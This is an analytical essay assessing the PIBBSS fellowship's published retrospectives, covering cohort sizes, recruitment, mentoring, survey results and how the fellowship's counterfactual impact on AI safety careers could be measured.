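# What the PIBBSS fellowship reports show about bringing researchers from other sciences into AI alignment

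## The fellowship and the reports published on it

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is a research organization that brings scholars from other disciplines into AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers and users intend. According to PIBBSS, Nora Ammann and a colleague who goes by TJ founded it in 2021. Since 2022 it has run a three-month fellowship. Fellows are usually doctoral students or postdocs in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics, philosophy or law. They receive a stipend and work on a research project, in most cases with an experienced alignment researcher as a mentor. The organization now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship has kept the old name.

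After each of the first three summers, the organizers published a retrospective assessing that year's cohort. The posts appeared on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites that many people in AI safety read. They are the fullest public evidence on whether the fellowship works, but they are the organizers' assessments of their own program.

### Why look outside computer science

The AI systems that most worry alignment researchers have not been built yet. One way to reason about them is to study things that already behave intelligently. Brains pursue goals, evolution finds good designs without a designer, and laws and markets restrain powerful actors with mixed success. Alignment researchers often cite human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people use contraception, so a process that selects for one thing can evidently produce a creature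 that wants something else. The same might be true of a neural network trained on a fixed objective. An evolutionary biologist may know which parts of that comparison are sound and which are plausible but untested.

In its first retrospective, *Reflections on the PIBBSS Fellowship 2022*, PIBBSS called this line of thought its "bet". The organizers thought other disciplines could offer both existing knowledge about intelligent and complex behaviour and people whose different training might let them notice problems and opportunities that alignment researchers had neglected. They granted that familiarity with machine learning is important for progress, but thought the field made too little use of everything else. They attributed this neglect to the distance between disciplines. A biologist, for example, has little professional reason to learn alignment, and few alignment researchers have the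 years it takes to learn biology.

Nešić (2024) wrote in *Retrospective*, the post on the 2023 cohort, that the organizers knew of no other programme that set out to give researchers from these fields a way into technical AI safety. The natural comparison is MATS, a larger mentored research programme whose scholars mostly work on agendas their mentors have already established.

PIBBSS cautioned that researchers who borrow from nature must stay "vigilant about the disanalogies", the differences that can invalidate a comparison. A brain grows inside a body with limited energy, while a language model learns from text in a data centre, so a finding about brains that depends on the energy limit may not apply to the model. The first retreat, outside Oxford, had sessions on telling good analogies from bad ones. The organizers also said they were sceptical of being "interdisciplinary for the sake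 of it" and wanted each project to have a specific idea behind it, or at least a reason to think the borrowed material mattered.

Ideas from other sciences are easier to bring into agent foundations than into prosaic alignment. Agent foundations is theoretical work on what agency, goals and rational decision are. Decision theorists and cognitive scientists already ask much the same questions, so they and alignment researchers largely share a vocabulary. Prosaic alignment is work aimed at systems built with current machine-learning methods, and researchers from other sciences share less of its vocabulary. PIBBSS wrote after the first summer that applying evolutionary theory to deep learning would require a much more detailed account of how the two processes correspond than anyone yet had. The organizers acknowledged, however, that work in agent foundations is further from having any practical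 effect on AI systems.

PIBBSS later made a broader case in its funding application on Manifund, a site where donors support charitable projects. It compared AI safety with vaccine safety, which required immunology, microbiology and epidemiology together. The comparison supports the idea that a hard safety problem can need several sciences. It gives less support to the original bet, because immunologists study the immune system that a vaccine acts on, whereas a neuroscientist who joins the fellowship has studied brains and must still show that the results transfer to artificial networks.

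### What the organizers hoped to gain

PIBBSS listed four benefits that its organizers had expected before the first cohort began. Insights from a fellow's discipline would reach the mentor and, through the research output, the wider alignment community. The programme would attract people able and willing to do alignment or AI governance research. It would build links with other fields, making later exchanges easier. Finally, it would provide evidence on whether such research is valuable and whether anyone can organize it successfully.

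These hopes need different kinds of evidence. A finished paper shows that a fellow was productive, but an insight has reached alignment research only if alignment researchers make some use of it. For recruitment, the organizers looked for trajectory changes, which are lasting shifts in a fellow's research direction or career towards AI safety. They also described recruitment as "hits-based", meaning that a few exceptional recruits could justify the cost of a whole cohort, so an average over all fellows would miss much of what they were looking for.

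Even when a fellow's trajectory really changes, the fellowship may have had little to do with it. The fellowship's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a physicist had already decided to move into AI safety and would have found another way in by the autumn, the fellowship sped up the move by a few months at most. Links between fields are even harder to attribute to a single summer.

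The hope of learning something is unusual because even a failed programme could fulfil it. If the fellowship showed that biologists and alignment researchers have little to say to each other, funders could spend their money elsewhere. Outsiders benefit from such a finding only if the organizers publish enough detail for others to check it, so the gaps in the retrospectives limit what outsiders can learn.

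The organizers published this list after the summer it describes. In the original call for fellows, PIBBSS had named only one general aim, the transfer of knowledge towards building AI systems aligned with human interests. By February 2024 Nešić was describing the fellowship as "centrally a talent intervention". He still listed new ideas among its benefits, but the emphasis had moved to people. This makes it harder to compare years, because a cohort that produced little notable research could still count as a success by the later standard if enough of its members stayed in the field.

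### Three retrospectives and their gaps

The post on the 2022 cohort appeared on LessWrong on 11 December 2022, according to the site's *PIBBSS* index page. Ammann and TJ ran the fellowship that year, according to a PIBBSS job advertisement for their successor as project manager, and the EA Forum copy is under Ammann's account. They wrote the post for other people and groups doing similar work. It is the most self-critical of the three posts, with a section on failures and an appendix that discusses the research portfolio by area.

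The post does not discuss individual projects, apart from a few that the organizers briefly name as highlights. A reader on the EA Forum asked why even those had no links. PIBBSS replied that much of the work was still unpublished. Some teams had submitted papers to academic venues, some wanted to develop their results further or check whether publishing them could do harm, and some projects had mainly informed the mentor's own research. The organizers added that an outside evaluator could ask for a more detailed report, subject to limits on sharing the information. These are ordinary reasons for a delay of a few months, but readers of the post still cannot test the organizers' view of which projects went well.

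Nešić posted the retrospective on the 2023 cohort on 16 February 2024, on behalf of Ammann and himself. He said it was for people who want to form an opinion of the fellowship's impact and people who run similar programmes or plan to. He described the post as building on "an extensive internal report" from September 2023, the month the fellowship ended. The post is more open about research than the 2022 report, with an appendix that covers the projects of all 18 fellows, including one who submitted no written work. But it is less open about problems, since it lacks the section on failures that the 2022 report had. Readers cannot tell whether the internal report included one.

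The retrospective on the 2024 cohort followed in December 2024, and the AI Alignment Forum's *Postmortems & Retrospectives* page lists it under Nešić's name. It is the shortest of the three and states no intended audience, though it invites readers to apply for the next round. PIBBSS listed every fellow's work, mostly with links to recorded presentations, and named a few areas for improvement in a line each. In a closing note, it offered funders the "full version of this report". The public has only the short version, so other readers can't see anything the organizers may have told funders about weaker projects or disappointing matches between fellows and mentors.

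All three posts came out while the organization needed something from its readers. In December 2022 the organizers had applied for money to run the fellowship again. In February 2024 they were choosing the next cohort, and in December 2024 they were collecting expressions of interest while they waited for funding. This doesn't make the posts unreliable, and the 2022 post includes a good deal that reflects poorly on the organizers. But it is a reason to give more weight to the failures the organizers admit than to their general enthusiasm, and to prefer claims that an outsider can check, such as a published paper or a new job.

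### The cohorts up to December 2026

The figures for the first three cohorts come from the retrospectives, and the 2025 figures come from the fellowship's host that year. The later rows come from calls for applicants, which describe what was planned.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Place | Time together in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 14 | Retreats near Oxford and Prague | Two retreats; optional shared office in Prague |
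| 2023 | 18 | 11 | Prague | Six weeks, plus two retreats of 4–5 days |
| 2024 | 12 (one project each) | no total given | London | Three months |
| 2025 | 17 in residence | no figure | San Francisco | Three-month programme; length of residence not given |
| Summer 2026 | no figure | no figure | London | Three-month programme, June to September |
| 2026–27 | about 20 planned | no figure | Cape Town | About three months, November to February |

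PIBBSS organized the first cohort with existential-risk initiatives in Switzerland and at Stanford and a research centre at Charles University in Prague, on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The biggest change over the next two years was that the fellowship moved from mostly remote work to a full summer in one building.

In January 2024 PIBBSS added a second programme, for research affiliates. It offered them a salary for an initial six months, with the possibility of extension, to pursue their own research agendas. The organizers wanted affiliates who already understood AI risk well, while the fellowship takes people who may be new to it. PIBBSS's Manifund application lists the achievements of both programmes side by side, which makes them easy to confuse, but an affiliate's paper is not evidence that a three-month fellowship can turn a newcomer into an alignment researcher.

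Ammann stepped down from the leadership in June 2024 to join the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. On 1 July, Ammann (2024) announced in *New Executive Team & Board* that Lucas Teixeira and Nešić would take over. Teixeira took charge of research, and Nešić continued to run operations. Ammann joined a new board with four others, including Gabriel Weil, a law professor and 2023 fellow. In a comment on a donor's post, *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024), she confirmed that she had left in June and described a turn towards theory that researchers can test on real systems. Others in the discussion disputed this change.

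The 2025 fellowship added a track on cooperative AI. The cohort worked at Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco for AI safety groups. A March 2026 appeal for donations to Mox, published in Manifund's newsletter *The Fox Says*, reported 17 fellows in residence there.

PrincInt was using its new name by early January 2026, when it advertised the summer fellowship in London. In the same notice it offered two-year postdoctoral posts with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, for work on the mathematics behind interpretability. Interpretability is research on what happens inside a trained neural network. Iliad's *Announcing* post describes another London programme that summer, a three-month fellowship in technical alignment run in collaboration with PrincInt. The participants in that programme are not part of the PIBBSS cohort.

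The Cape Town cohort is the first to meet outside the northern summer. Applications closed on 20 July 2026, and PIBBSS promised to announce decisions by mid-September and start the fellowship in November. On that timetable, the fellows would be a few weeks into their projects in early December 2026, but no public account yet confirms that they have begun.

In the same call, the organizers report over 73 alumni, but the 2022 to 2025 cohorts in the table add up to 67. The difference could come from affiliates, the London fellows of 2026, or members of the 2025 cohort who did not live in San Francisco. The organizers do not break down the alumni figure, so it cannot serve as the denominator for a success rate.

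Searches under both names, PIBBSS and PrincInt, found no public retrospective on the 2025 or 2026 cohorts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* is the nearest substitute, but it covers only part of one year. It presents some promising outputs from programmes the foundation supports, including the cooperative AI track at PIBBSS and a similar partnership with MATS. A funder's selection of good work is useful for finding the papers, but it leaves out the fellows whose projects stalled. The latest public account of a whole cohort is still the one from December 2024.

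## Programme records: whom it recruited and what the organizers changed

Before the first summer, the organizers did not know whether strong researchers from the natural and social sciences would apply. They recruited partly by word of mouth. Gajdova (2022), in *PIBBSS Fellowship*, a notice on the EA Forum and LessWrong that January, offered $500 to anyone who referred a successful applicant and $100 for a referral who reached an interview. She expected PIBBSS to interview 20 to 40 people and accept 5 to 15. In the end it invited about 40 to interviews and took 20, as PIBBSS reported after the summer:

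| Stage | People | Share of previous stage | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 121 | – | 100% |
| Received a work task | about 60 | about 50% | about 50% |
| Received an interview invitation | about 40 | about 67% | about 33% |
| Accepted an offer | 20 | about 50% | about 17% |

The last row counts only applicants who accepted an offer. Others may have declined one, so PIBBSS may have made offers to more than one applicant in six.

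Neither of the next two retrospectives has a table like this, but the organizers described the selection process in replies to *Why I funded PIBBSS*. People who knew the programme well, such as alumni and former mentors, read CVs and letters. Applicants who passed did trial research tasks, then were interviewed and matched with mentors, who had the final say. As applications grew, PIBBSS raised its standards, so about the same number passed the first stage in each of the two most recent years. Kidd, who wrote the post, urged PIBBSS to publish its selection process and invite criticism of it. The 2024 fellowship lead agreed that this was important and said PIBBSS did not do it very well.

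Most of the fellows in the programme's first year, 2022, were new to technical alignment research. Six of the 20 had negligible exposure to AI risk, ten were aware of it but had not encountered the technical discussions, and four already had technical exposure. It is harder to establish whether the fellowship still reaches newcomers, because PIBBSS did not publish the same breakdown for 2023 or 2024, and some of its later changes favour applicants who already know something about AI.

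### The shortage of social scientists

About five of the first fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience or cognitive science, and three from biology. Two were economists, one was a chemist and one was a computational social scientist. Judging by the applicant pool, PIBBSS thought it had done particularly well at attracting people from philosophy, physics and the brain sciences, and acceptably with biology and computational social science. It thought it had done badly with legal and political theory, institutional economics and analytical sociology (which explains social patterns through individuals' choices and interactions), and called this a missed opportunity.

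The organizers had asked for such people in the January notice, where Gajdova named sociology, legal theory, political economy and social anthropology. The referral bounty may not have helped, since readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum probably know more physicists and philosophers than legal theorists. The mentors' interests may matter too, because a legal theorist needs an alignment researcher who wants to supervise a project on law.

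PIBBSS again named sociology, along with linguistics, in its call for 2023. Nešić later reported that most of the fellows' work had dealt with natural or biological systems. He wrote that the organizers still believed there were valuable lessons to learn from social systems, but had made more progress in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory. The exceptions included Weil, the law professor, who worked on legal liability, and Ninell Oldenburg, who modelled how artificial agents could learn the rules of a community they join.

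The gap was, if anything, wider in 2024. None of the 12 projects PIBBSS listed was about law, political institutions or markets. The closest to social science was Aron Vallinder's study of how cooperation evolves among language models. The organizers said they wanted a better balance of research directions in future but did not mention the social sciences.

The years are not fully comparable, because in 2022 the organizers described who had applied, while for 2023 and 2024 only the work of accepted fellows is public. It is therefore unclear whether few social scientists apply or whether many do and mentors prefer physicists. Better advertising would help only if too few apply. Later calls for applications don't resolve this. PrincInt named economics and political theory among its fields for summer 2026, and PIBBSS (2026) added media studies and the humanities for its Cape Town cohort, but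 the January 2022 notice listed similar fields and brought in few fellows from them.

### Research experience and academic careers

PIBBSS designed the fellowship for people with graduate-level research experience or the equivalent, but in 2022 it also admitted some with less. These fellows tended to have a harder time, and the organizers thought more structure would have helped them. PIBBSS said it would be less likely to accept anyone below graduate level and would look for other ways to bring promising beginners into the field.

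The next cohort was considerably more experienced. Nešić put the rise in average research experience at about three years and described the typical fellow as a late-stage doctoral student or a postdoc. PIBBSS reported that average seniority rose again in 2024 but gave no figure. In cohorts this small, a few people can shift the average. Two professors with 20 more years of experience than the people they replaced would raise the average of a group of 18 by more than two years. Nešić's description of the typical fellow suggests that the 2023 rise reflected a broader shift rather than a few outliers. It is hard to tell for 2024, since the cohort had only 12 members and one was an assistant professor of mathematics. In its call for 2025, PIBBSS aimed the programme "centrally" at doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, though it still encouraged others with comparable experience to apply.

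People at that stage usually have obligations to an academic career. PIBBSS found in 2022 that these could cut into the time fellows gave to their projects. They could also influence a project's topic, scope and form, sometimes without anyone saying so. The main example was publication, because a postdoc looking for a job needs papers in academic venues and a forum post counts for little. But a paper can take many months to write and get through review, and the fellowship lasted 12 weeks. The organizers suspected that academic incentives had led fellows to aim for papers. As a result, less work became public by the end of the summer, and other alignment researchers had to wait before they could criticize it or build on it.

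There is a reasonable case for peer-reviewed publication, even though it is slower than posting on a forum. A reviewer from the fellow's own discipline is more likely than most forum readers to notice a misuse of, say, evolutionary theory, and a published paper makes it easier to work on alignment without leaving academia. The organizers seem to have come somewhat closer to this view, since in 2024 they listed "more publication-ready research outputs" among the improvements on the previous year.

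After the first summer, PIBBSS planned to be more careful about admitting people with conflicting incentives and to encourage fellows to release interim results. The first plan is hard to reconcile with the preference for experienced applicants, because late-stage doctoral students and postdocs are under heavy pressure to publish. Requiring fellows to work nearly full-time doesn't solve the problem. Gajdova had told a prospective applicant in January 2022 that the fellowship required this for 10 to 12 weeks, and the organizers still had trouble with conflicting incentives that summer.

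### Teaching, output and mentors

The first fellows prepared in a six-week reading group on AI risk. At the opening retreat, they heard introductory lectures on information theory and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. At a second retreat, a few weeks before the end, they presented their research and practised "double crux", a method for finding the exact point a disagreement depends on. PIBBSS thought it had introduced newcomers to AI risk better than it had expected. But it had not taught them enough machine learning, which particularly held back fellows in prosaic alignment. The projects in that area that gained momentum tended to belong to fellows who already knew the subject.

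The organizers planned to teach more about machine-learning algorithms and interpretability, and to give more weight to previous machine-learning experience when choosing fellows for prosaic projects. It is unclear whether they carried out the teaching plan, because Nešić described the 2023 reading groups only as a way to bring fellows up to speed on key issues in AI risk. There is more evidence that selection changed. In a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ammann wrote that PIBBSS had tried to include some people or projects from empirical machine learning, and she endorsed a share of roughly 10 to 15 per cent. Above 20 per cent, she would start to worry that the programme was losing something essential.

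Selecting for machine-learning experience is easier than teaching it, but it has a drawback for a programme meant to bring in outsiders. A neuroscientist who already trains neural networks starts out closer to AI safety, so the fellowship probably changes that person's career less. As an alternative, PIBBSS said in its Manifund funding application that it pairs senior theorists with experienced machine-learning engineers. But its example was a research affiliate, not a fellow, and after the 2024 fellowship PIBBSS still listed technical support for experimental work among the things to improve.

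The organizers considered low visible output the main problem of the first summer, or close to it. In 2023 they asked each fellow for three project reports, at the start, middle and end. The reports covered the project's goal and plan, how it might reduce AI risk, what could make it fail, and progress so far. Fellows spent the second half of the summer in Prague, where PIBBSS provided an office and accommodation. They finished with a public symposium that had about 170 unique visitors.

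Nešić believed that the reports had increased the amount and quality of the research that fellows could show by the end, and that the residency had contributed significantly to their research and motivation. One fellow wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages during about six weeks in the Prague office. The reports mainly gave fellows deadlines and kept the organizers informed. The symposium addressed the 2022 complaint more directly, because it let outsiders see unfinished work without waiting for a paper. The attendance figure is evidence of interest, but some visitors may have come out of curiosity. Showing that alignment researchers used what they heard would take citations or follow-up projects.

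Mentors were also scarce. After the first summer, the organizers considered replacing some of the mentors' time with help from staff, other fellows or junior AI researchers. In 2023 some mentors took two fellows, and a handful of fellows had no mentor at all. PIBBSS allowed fellows to go without a mentor only when the organizers were excited about the proposed research and had enough evidence that the person could work independently. Nešić judged that going without mentors had essentially worked and could partly relieve the field's shortage of them. But because the organizers chose the people who needed the least help, their success is weak evidence of how other fellows would do without a mentor.

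The 2024 full-summer residency was at LISA, a London office for AI safety researchers. PIBBSS also hired a programme director, Clem von Stengel, who organized regular events and drew on researchers in the city. In 2023, two people had shared the organizing, which took the equivalent of one and a half full-time jobs. PIBBSS reported that the response to the new post was quite positive and that fellows liked being around people working intensely on interesting problems.

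The programme had no closing retreat because of budget cuts, and the organizers regretted its absence. They wrote that a clean ending mattered more than they had expected. They also listed better cohort cohesion among the needed improvements, even though these fellows had about twice as long together as the 2023 cohort. A few days away together may bring a group closer in ways that months in a busy shared office do not. PIBBSS plans both an opening and a closing retreat for the 2026–27 cohort.

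### Separating the effects of the changes

The organizers were happier with the research in 2023 than in 2022, but it is hard to say which of their changes was responsible. A late-stage doctoral student has usually written papers before and would probably finish more in 12 weeks than a beginner, even at home and without deadlines. But the 2022 fellows might also have produced more with regular reports or six weeks in a shared office. PIBBSS introduced the reports and the residency in 2023, when the average fellow had three more years of experience than in 2022. The organizers were also running the programme for the second time, with a stronger focus on output. ChatGPT came out between the two summers and probably drew more academics towards AI safety.

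The 2023 fellows worked remotely for the first half of the summer and in Prague for the second. If they produced more in August, that wouldn't show that the residency was the cause, because researchers tend to write up their results at the end of a project wherever they are.

The effects of the 2024 changes are also hard to separate. The residency doubled in length, the fellows' seniority rose again, the cohort shrank by a third, and a dedicated programme director took over. Projects also worked more with current machine-learning systems. This shift alone could explain some of the publication-ready work, since an experiment on an existing model can produce a result within a summer, while a new theory of agency may take years.

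PIBBSS could learn more from records it presumably already has. It could compare junior and senior fellows within a single cohort, which would hold the residency and the reports constant. It could also find out what happened to the roughly 20 people who reached the interview stage in 2022 and did not join. They would be an imperfect comparison group, because the organizers or mentors presumably rated most of them below the fellows, but their careers would give some idea of what applicants do without the fellowship. None of the three retrospectives includes such a comparison, so for now anyone who wants to reproduce the programme has to copy all of it or guess which parts matter.

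### The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town

One group, the nonprofit AI Safety South Africa, has tried to build on the whole format. It ran the first Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town from January to April 2026, separately from PIBBSS's own Cape Town cohort. Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, and how they can help people cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* credits PIBBSS's fellowship methodology as the basis for the programme. PIBBSS also provided operational support, and Nešić sat on the advisory committee, so the programme was not a fully independent trial of the method.

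The fellowship opened with a retreat and ended with a public showcase, which more than 80 guests attended. Fellows had outside mentors as well as research managers, who helped with their projects and gave career coaching, so less depended on the mentors.

Admissions were very different from those at PIBBSS. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) invited exceptional people at any career stage, including undergraduates. The organizers' funding appeal, Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025), reported more than 1,000 applicants, of whom about one in 100 were accepted. That is much stricter than PIBBSS's one in six in 2022, but a call open to undergraduates also draws on a far larger pool. If the junior fellows did well, this selection might be the reason, so their success would not show that PIBBSS was wrong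 to prefer experienced researchers.

The Cape Town organizers budgeted about $20,500 per fellow, with 46 per cent for stipends and 9 per cent for the research managers. PIBBSS had estimated on Manifund that an additional fellow cost about $30,000 for three months, though it warned that its figures could be too high. When the Cape Town organizers appealed for funding, they had money for only six fellows. They thought this was too few for a useful network and wanted 12 to 15, but ended up with ten.

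The research from the first round includes a tool for testing whether AI agents can faithfully represent people's views in a group discussion, and a benchmark for whether agents know when to share private information. The Cooperative AI Foundation named four fellows who presented at the showcase, and the fellows' research posters are public. Leo Hyams, the director of AI Safety South Africa, called the programme "a great success" in a later comment on the funding appeal. The foundation was linking to an impact report by 8 June 2026, less than three months after the fellows finished. That is too soon to know how many of the ten will stay in AI safety.

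## Organizers' estimates and participant surveys

In December 2022, about three months after the first fellowship ended, PIBBSS estimated how many of its 20 fellows had benefited. The posts on the next two cohorts describe good outcomes but do not estimate how many fellows benefited.

| Estimate | Fellows | Share of 20 | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made interesting progress on promising research | at least 6–10 | 30–50% | Organizers' judgement, without criteria |
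| Gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment | at least 11–15 | 55–75% | Organizers' belief, without a test or survey |
| Felt a significant counterfactual impact | 12 | 60% | Many had little or no earlier exposure |

PIBBSS did not define interesting progress or say who assessed it, though mentors' opinions probably played a part. Its examples included work on how brains shape their own rewards, on goal-directed behaviour as a dynamical system, and on how well people could resist manipulation by future AI systems. One of the two teams studying dynamical systems had posted its work on the Alignment Forum, so outsiders could judge that project. The wording "at least 6–10" is also odd, because "at least" sets a minimum, while a range allows for error in both directions. Perhaps the organizers were confident that six fellows had made interesting progress and thought that four more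 arguably had.

The second estimate, 11 to 15 fellows, is listed under trajectory changes but counts exposure. Anyone who spends six weeks in a reading group on AI risk and then a summer on an alignment project gets plenty of exposure. Four fellows already had technical exposure when they arrived, so the estimate covers most of the other 16, who had more to gain. The organizers expected "some of them" to stay involved and make meaningful contributions, but didn't say how many.

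### Low prior exposure and counterfactual impact

The figure of 12 comes closest to a claim that the fellowship made a difference. PIBBSS explained it by saying that many of these fellows had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand, but that describes only where they started. A chemist new to the technical arguments has more room to change than someone who already works on them, but may still return to chemistry after the fellowship.

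The organizers had some later behaviour in mind, since they wrote that some fellows had changed their research direction or career, some had taken jobs and others had helped to build the field. But they did not say how many of the 12 had done any of these things. Sixteen fellows lacked technical exposure, so the organizers must have left at least four of these newcomers out of the 12, for reasons they did not give.

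Someone can also have little exposure to alignment and still be interested in it. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes, including PIBBSS. She quotes Jamie Bernardi, who ran courses at the training organization BlueDot Impact, as saying that people take these courses because they are "already interested in the topic". The same is probably true of a biologist who gives up a summer to work on alignment. Some of the 12 might have found another way into the field within a year or two.

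BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 graduates of that year's course went on to work roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 participants when it began. BlueDot estimated that only 20 of the 123 would not be in the field without the course, so it credited the course with about a fifth of the increase. PIBBSS looks for people who are further from AI safety, so its share could reasonably be higher, but BlueDot's estimate is a good reason not to count every newcomer who stays as a gain from the fellowship.

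PIBBSS wrote that it was "largely too early to tell" whether fellows would commit to alignment long-term. Before the first summer, sceptics had doubted that people from such varied fields would, but the organizers had seen nothing to confirm the doubt. Nešić, however, wrote that the 2023 fellows' lasting commitment had been a pleasant surprise and that PIBBSS had probably achieved more counterfactual moves into AI risk research than in 2022. He gave no number to compare with the 12.

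### Results by research area

The first retrospective also divides the 18 projects of 2022 by subject:

| Area | Fellows | Projects | PIBBSS's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | about 5 | 4 | Roughly half gained momentum (all nine projects in the first three areas) |
| Alignment of complex systems | about 4 | 3 | As above |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | about 2 | 2 | As above |
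| Foundations of prosaic alignment | about 5 | 5 | Some gained momentum, with more variation |
| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 | No success rate |
| Experimental prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 | No success rate |

PIBBSS grouped the first three areas together because all deal with the conceptual foundations of intelligent systems. Half of nine projects is four or five. The organizers did not define "momentum", which could mean anything from a nearly finished paper to an idea that the fellow and mentor wanted to pursue.

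The organizers thought this group succeeded because it shares a vocabulary with alignment research, so the fellowship mainly had to steer people towards the questions that matter for alignment. The five projects on the foundations of prosaic alignment often needed new concepts first. They used ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics to study interpretability, deception by machines and how AI systems might learn human values. After the fellowship, mentors were clearly less excited about these projects than about the others.

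The organizers linked success in this second group to earlier knowledge of machine learning. This is plausible, but in a group of five the link could depend on two or three people, who may also have had better mentors or more manageable questions. The organizers' own interests could have affected the comparison too, since they were writing and lecturing on the philosophy of alignment research at the time and may have found conceptual progress easier to recognize than progress on neural networks.

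PIBBSS gave no success rate for the prosaic projects, and readers can't calculate one from its estimate for the whole cohort. The four or five successful projects in the first group would have involved between four and seven fellows, because two of the nine projects apparently had two fellows each. If "momentum" and "interesting progress" mean the same thing, subtracting those fellows from the overall 6 to 10 leaves between zero and six of the other nine fellows. The organizers said some prosaic projects succeeded, so the number is above zero, but the success rate could still be very low or higher than in the first group.

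### The 2022 mentor survey

Ten mentors answered a survey after the first summer. Eight said the fellowship had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, and six of them said it had been better. The mentors said they had mainly gained new perspectives on their own research, contact with possible collaborators, and concrete results from the project.

These answers matter because experienced mentors are scarce. If the fellowship wasted their time, it could set alignment research back even while it trained newcomers. But the survey provides little evidence about fellows' careers, because a mentor can learn a lot from a neuroscientist who then returns to neuroscience.

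It also leaves out some mentors, since up to four of the 14 PIBBSS listed did not answer. Of those who did, 80 per cent were favourable. Among all 14, the favourable share would be 57 per cent (8 mentors) if the other four would all have called the fellowship a worse use of their time, and 86 per cent (12 mentors) if they would all have been favourable. The share who found it strictly better could be anywhere from 43 to 71 per cent, so it is not certain that most mentors preferred the fellowship to what they would otherwise have done. One of the 14, Peter Eckersley, died near the end of the programme. If the survey went to the other 13, the favourable share is between 62 and 85 per cent.

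Disappointed mentors may be less likely to reply, which would make the true share lower than 80 per cent, but mentors with successful projects might also be too busy to reply. PIBBSS did publish enough to allow this calculation. Thomas-Walters found that only two of the 17 programmes gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims about outcomes. MATS reported a response rate of 46 per cent for its alumni survey.

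### Testimonials from 2023

Nešić gave no scores or response counts for the second cohort. He reported that fellows were satisfied overall and had made useful connections, and that mentors strongly wanted the programme to continue. He also quoted anonymous comments from the final survey, four from fellows and seven from mentors. All are favourable, as expected when organizers choose comments for a public post, but some contain specific information.

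One fellow learned that methods from computational neuroscience do not carry over directly to interpretability and that some might be of no use there, but thought that studying the geometry of activity across whole populations of neurons was a good candidate. This comment is more useful than general praise for judging the programme's central idea, because it specifies which methods seemed to transfer. Another fellow counted five research collaborators and two engineering collaborators whom they would not have worked with without PIBBSS, and about 30 new people they felt able to approach with questions. A third became more confident about working in alignment after running experiments on a language model.

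Several mentors stressed how little supervision their fellows had needed. One received pages of mathematical and philosophical ideas every week. Another learned a theorem their fellow had proved, which connects whether decision-makers stick to their earlier plans with whether they would want to change how they make decisions. A new theorem is better evidence that a mentor learned something than a high satisfaction score would be, because other researchers can check it.

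Elsewhere in the post, Nešić quotes a long-standing alignment researcher who gave their fellow a 20 per cent chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in the field. This is encouraging for a programme that hopes for a few exceptional recruits, but it is one person's forecast, and that person still thought the outcome unlikely.

### The 2024 survey and comparisons between years

PIBBSS reported that six of eight mentors in the third year rated the outcomes at 7 out of 10 or higher. Eight of nine said they were "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely" to want to mentor again, but the combined figure doesn't show how many chose each answer. PIBBSS did not say how many mentors took part that summer, so non-response can't be calculated as it was for 2022.

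One mentor described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", the branch of interpretability that tries to work out the mechanisms inside a network. That rating places a newcomer's paper above most work in the area but well below the best, and it is more believable because it is moderate. The fellows' published comments are less informative because they mostly praise the London office and its food.

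The 2022 and 2024 survey results can't be read as a trend because they measure different things. The main question in 2022 was whether mentoring had been a good use of time. The scores published for 2024 cover project outcomes and willingness to return, and a mentor might rate a project 8 out of 10 and still wish they had spent the summer on their own research. PIBBSS did report that most mentors in 2024 found the fellowship more useful than their typical work, which is the closest match to the 2022 question, but it gave no number, and "typical work" may not be what a mentor would have done instead. Even if the questions had been identical, later results could look better without any improvement in the programme, because mentors who had a bad experience are less likely to come back.

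### Following the applicants who did not join

None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had published a comparison group. The obvious comparison group for PIBBSS is the roughly 20 people who reached the interview stage in 2022 but did not join, since they probably resembled the fellows much more than the average applicant did.

Thomas-Walters proposes checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. Both are largely public, so the study would not depend on people answering a survey. More than four years have passed since the 2022 admission decisions. If nearly as many of the applicants who did not join now work in the field, the estimate of 12 was probably much too high. Before running the study, PIBBSS would need the applicants' consent or a documented legal basis, because it collected their data to choose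 fellows, not to study careers.

The comparison would probably still overstate the effect, because the organizers picked the people they considered most promising. But it could instead hide a real benefit if rejected applicants joined MATS, or if people who turned PIBBSS down had better offers in AI safety.

To reduce the selection problem, Thomas-Walters recommends comparing applicants who scored just above the admission threshold with those who scored just below it, since their ranking is close to chance. This method, called regression discontinuity, may not suit PIBBSS well, because the organizers choose fellows only after interviews and matching with mentors, so there may be no single threshold. A better comparison group might be applicants whom the organizers rated highly but could not match with a mentor, since their rejection depended partly on which mentors were available that year.

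Small samples are a harder problem. If 10 of 20 fellows and 5 of 20 non-joiners now worked in AI safety, the difference would be 25 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −4 to 54 points, so chance could explain the result. With 67 people in each group, the number of fellows in the first four cohorts, the same proportions would give an interval of about 9 to 41 points. Thomas-Walters suggests pooling data from several programmes, though a pooled result would be less informative about PIBBSS in particular.

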